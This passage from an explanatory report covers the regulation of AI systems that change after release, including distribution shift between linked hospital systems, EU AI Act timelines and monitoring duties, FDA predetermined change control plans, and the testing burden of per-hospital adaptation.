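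A planned update can also affect systems that nobody has changed. For example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients afterwards and sets off alarms sooner for those with a high estimated risk. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its change plan allows, and its estimates become more accurate. But the second system's provider tested it on the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable. The change in the second system's inputs is a distribution shift, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

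The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements that the assessment checks. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation left the exception for learning systems unchanged. Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and it isn't obvious whether changes a system learns by itself count as design changes.

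Providers will also have to monitor their systems after release. A recital of the Act calls this monitoring key to addressing the risks of continued learning. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

These rules fit general-purpose assistants less well. CERRE notes that such assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare later versions against.

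### Change plans for medical software in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes along with the device itself. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
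2. The methods for developing, testing and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application for each one. The law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* that a change needs a new application if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria. The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance contains recommendations and isn't legally binding.

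The guidance also covers changes that the software makes automatically, which the National Law Review equates with continuous learning. Healthcare Dive reports that planned changes should be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify, and that the label should warn users that the device's performance may change. The manufacturer should also specify whether all devices will change in the same way or adapt to individual hospitals or patients.

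The amount of testing depends heavily on whether all hospitals use the same version of the software or each has its own. Suppose a plan allows intensive-care software to retrain on new data, provided each version passes 3,000 trials without a failure. The manufacturer doesn't have to estimate $\tau$, because it tests every version. If all hospitals use the same version, each update requires 3,000 trials. If the software adapts separately to 200 hospitals, each round of updates requires 600,000.

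This kind of plan works for changes that a manufacturer can describe and test in advance. Writing one for a general assistant that learns new tasks from its users is much harder, because nobody knows beforehand what those tasks will be.
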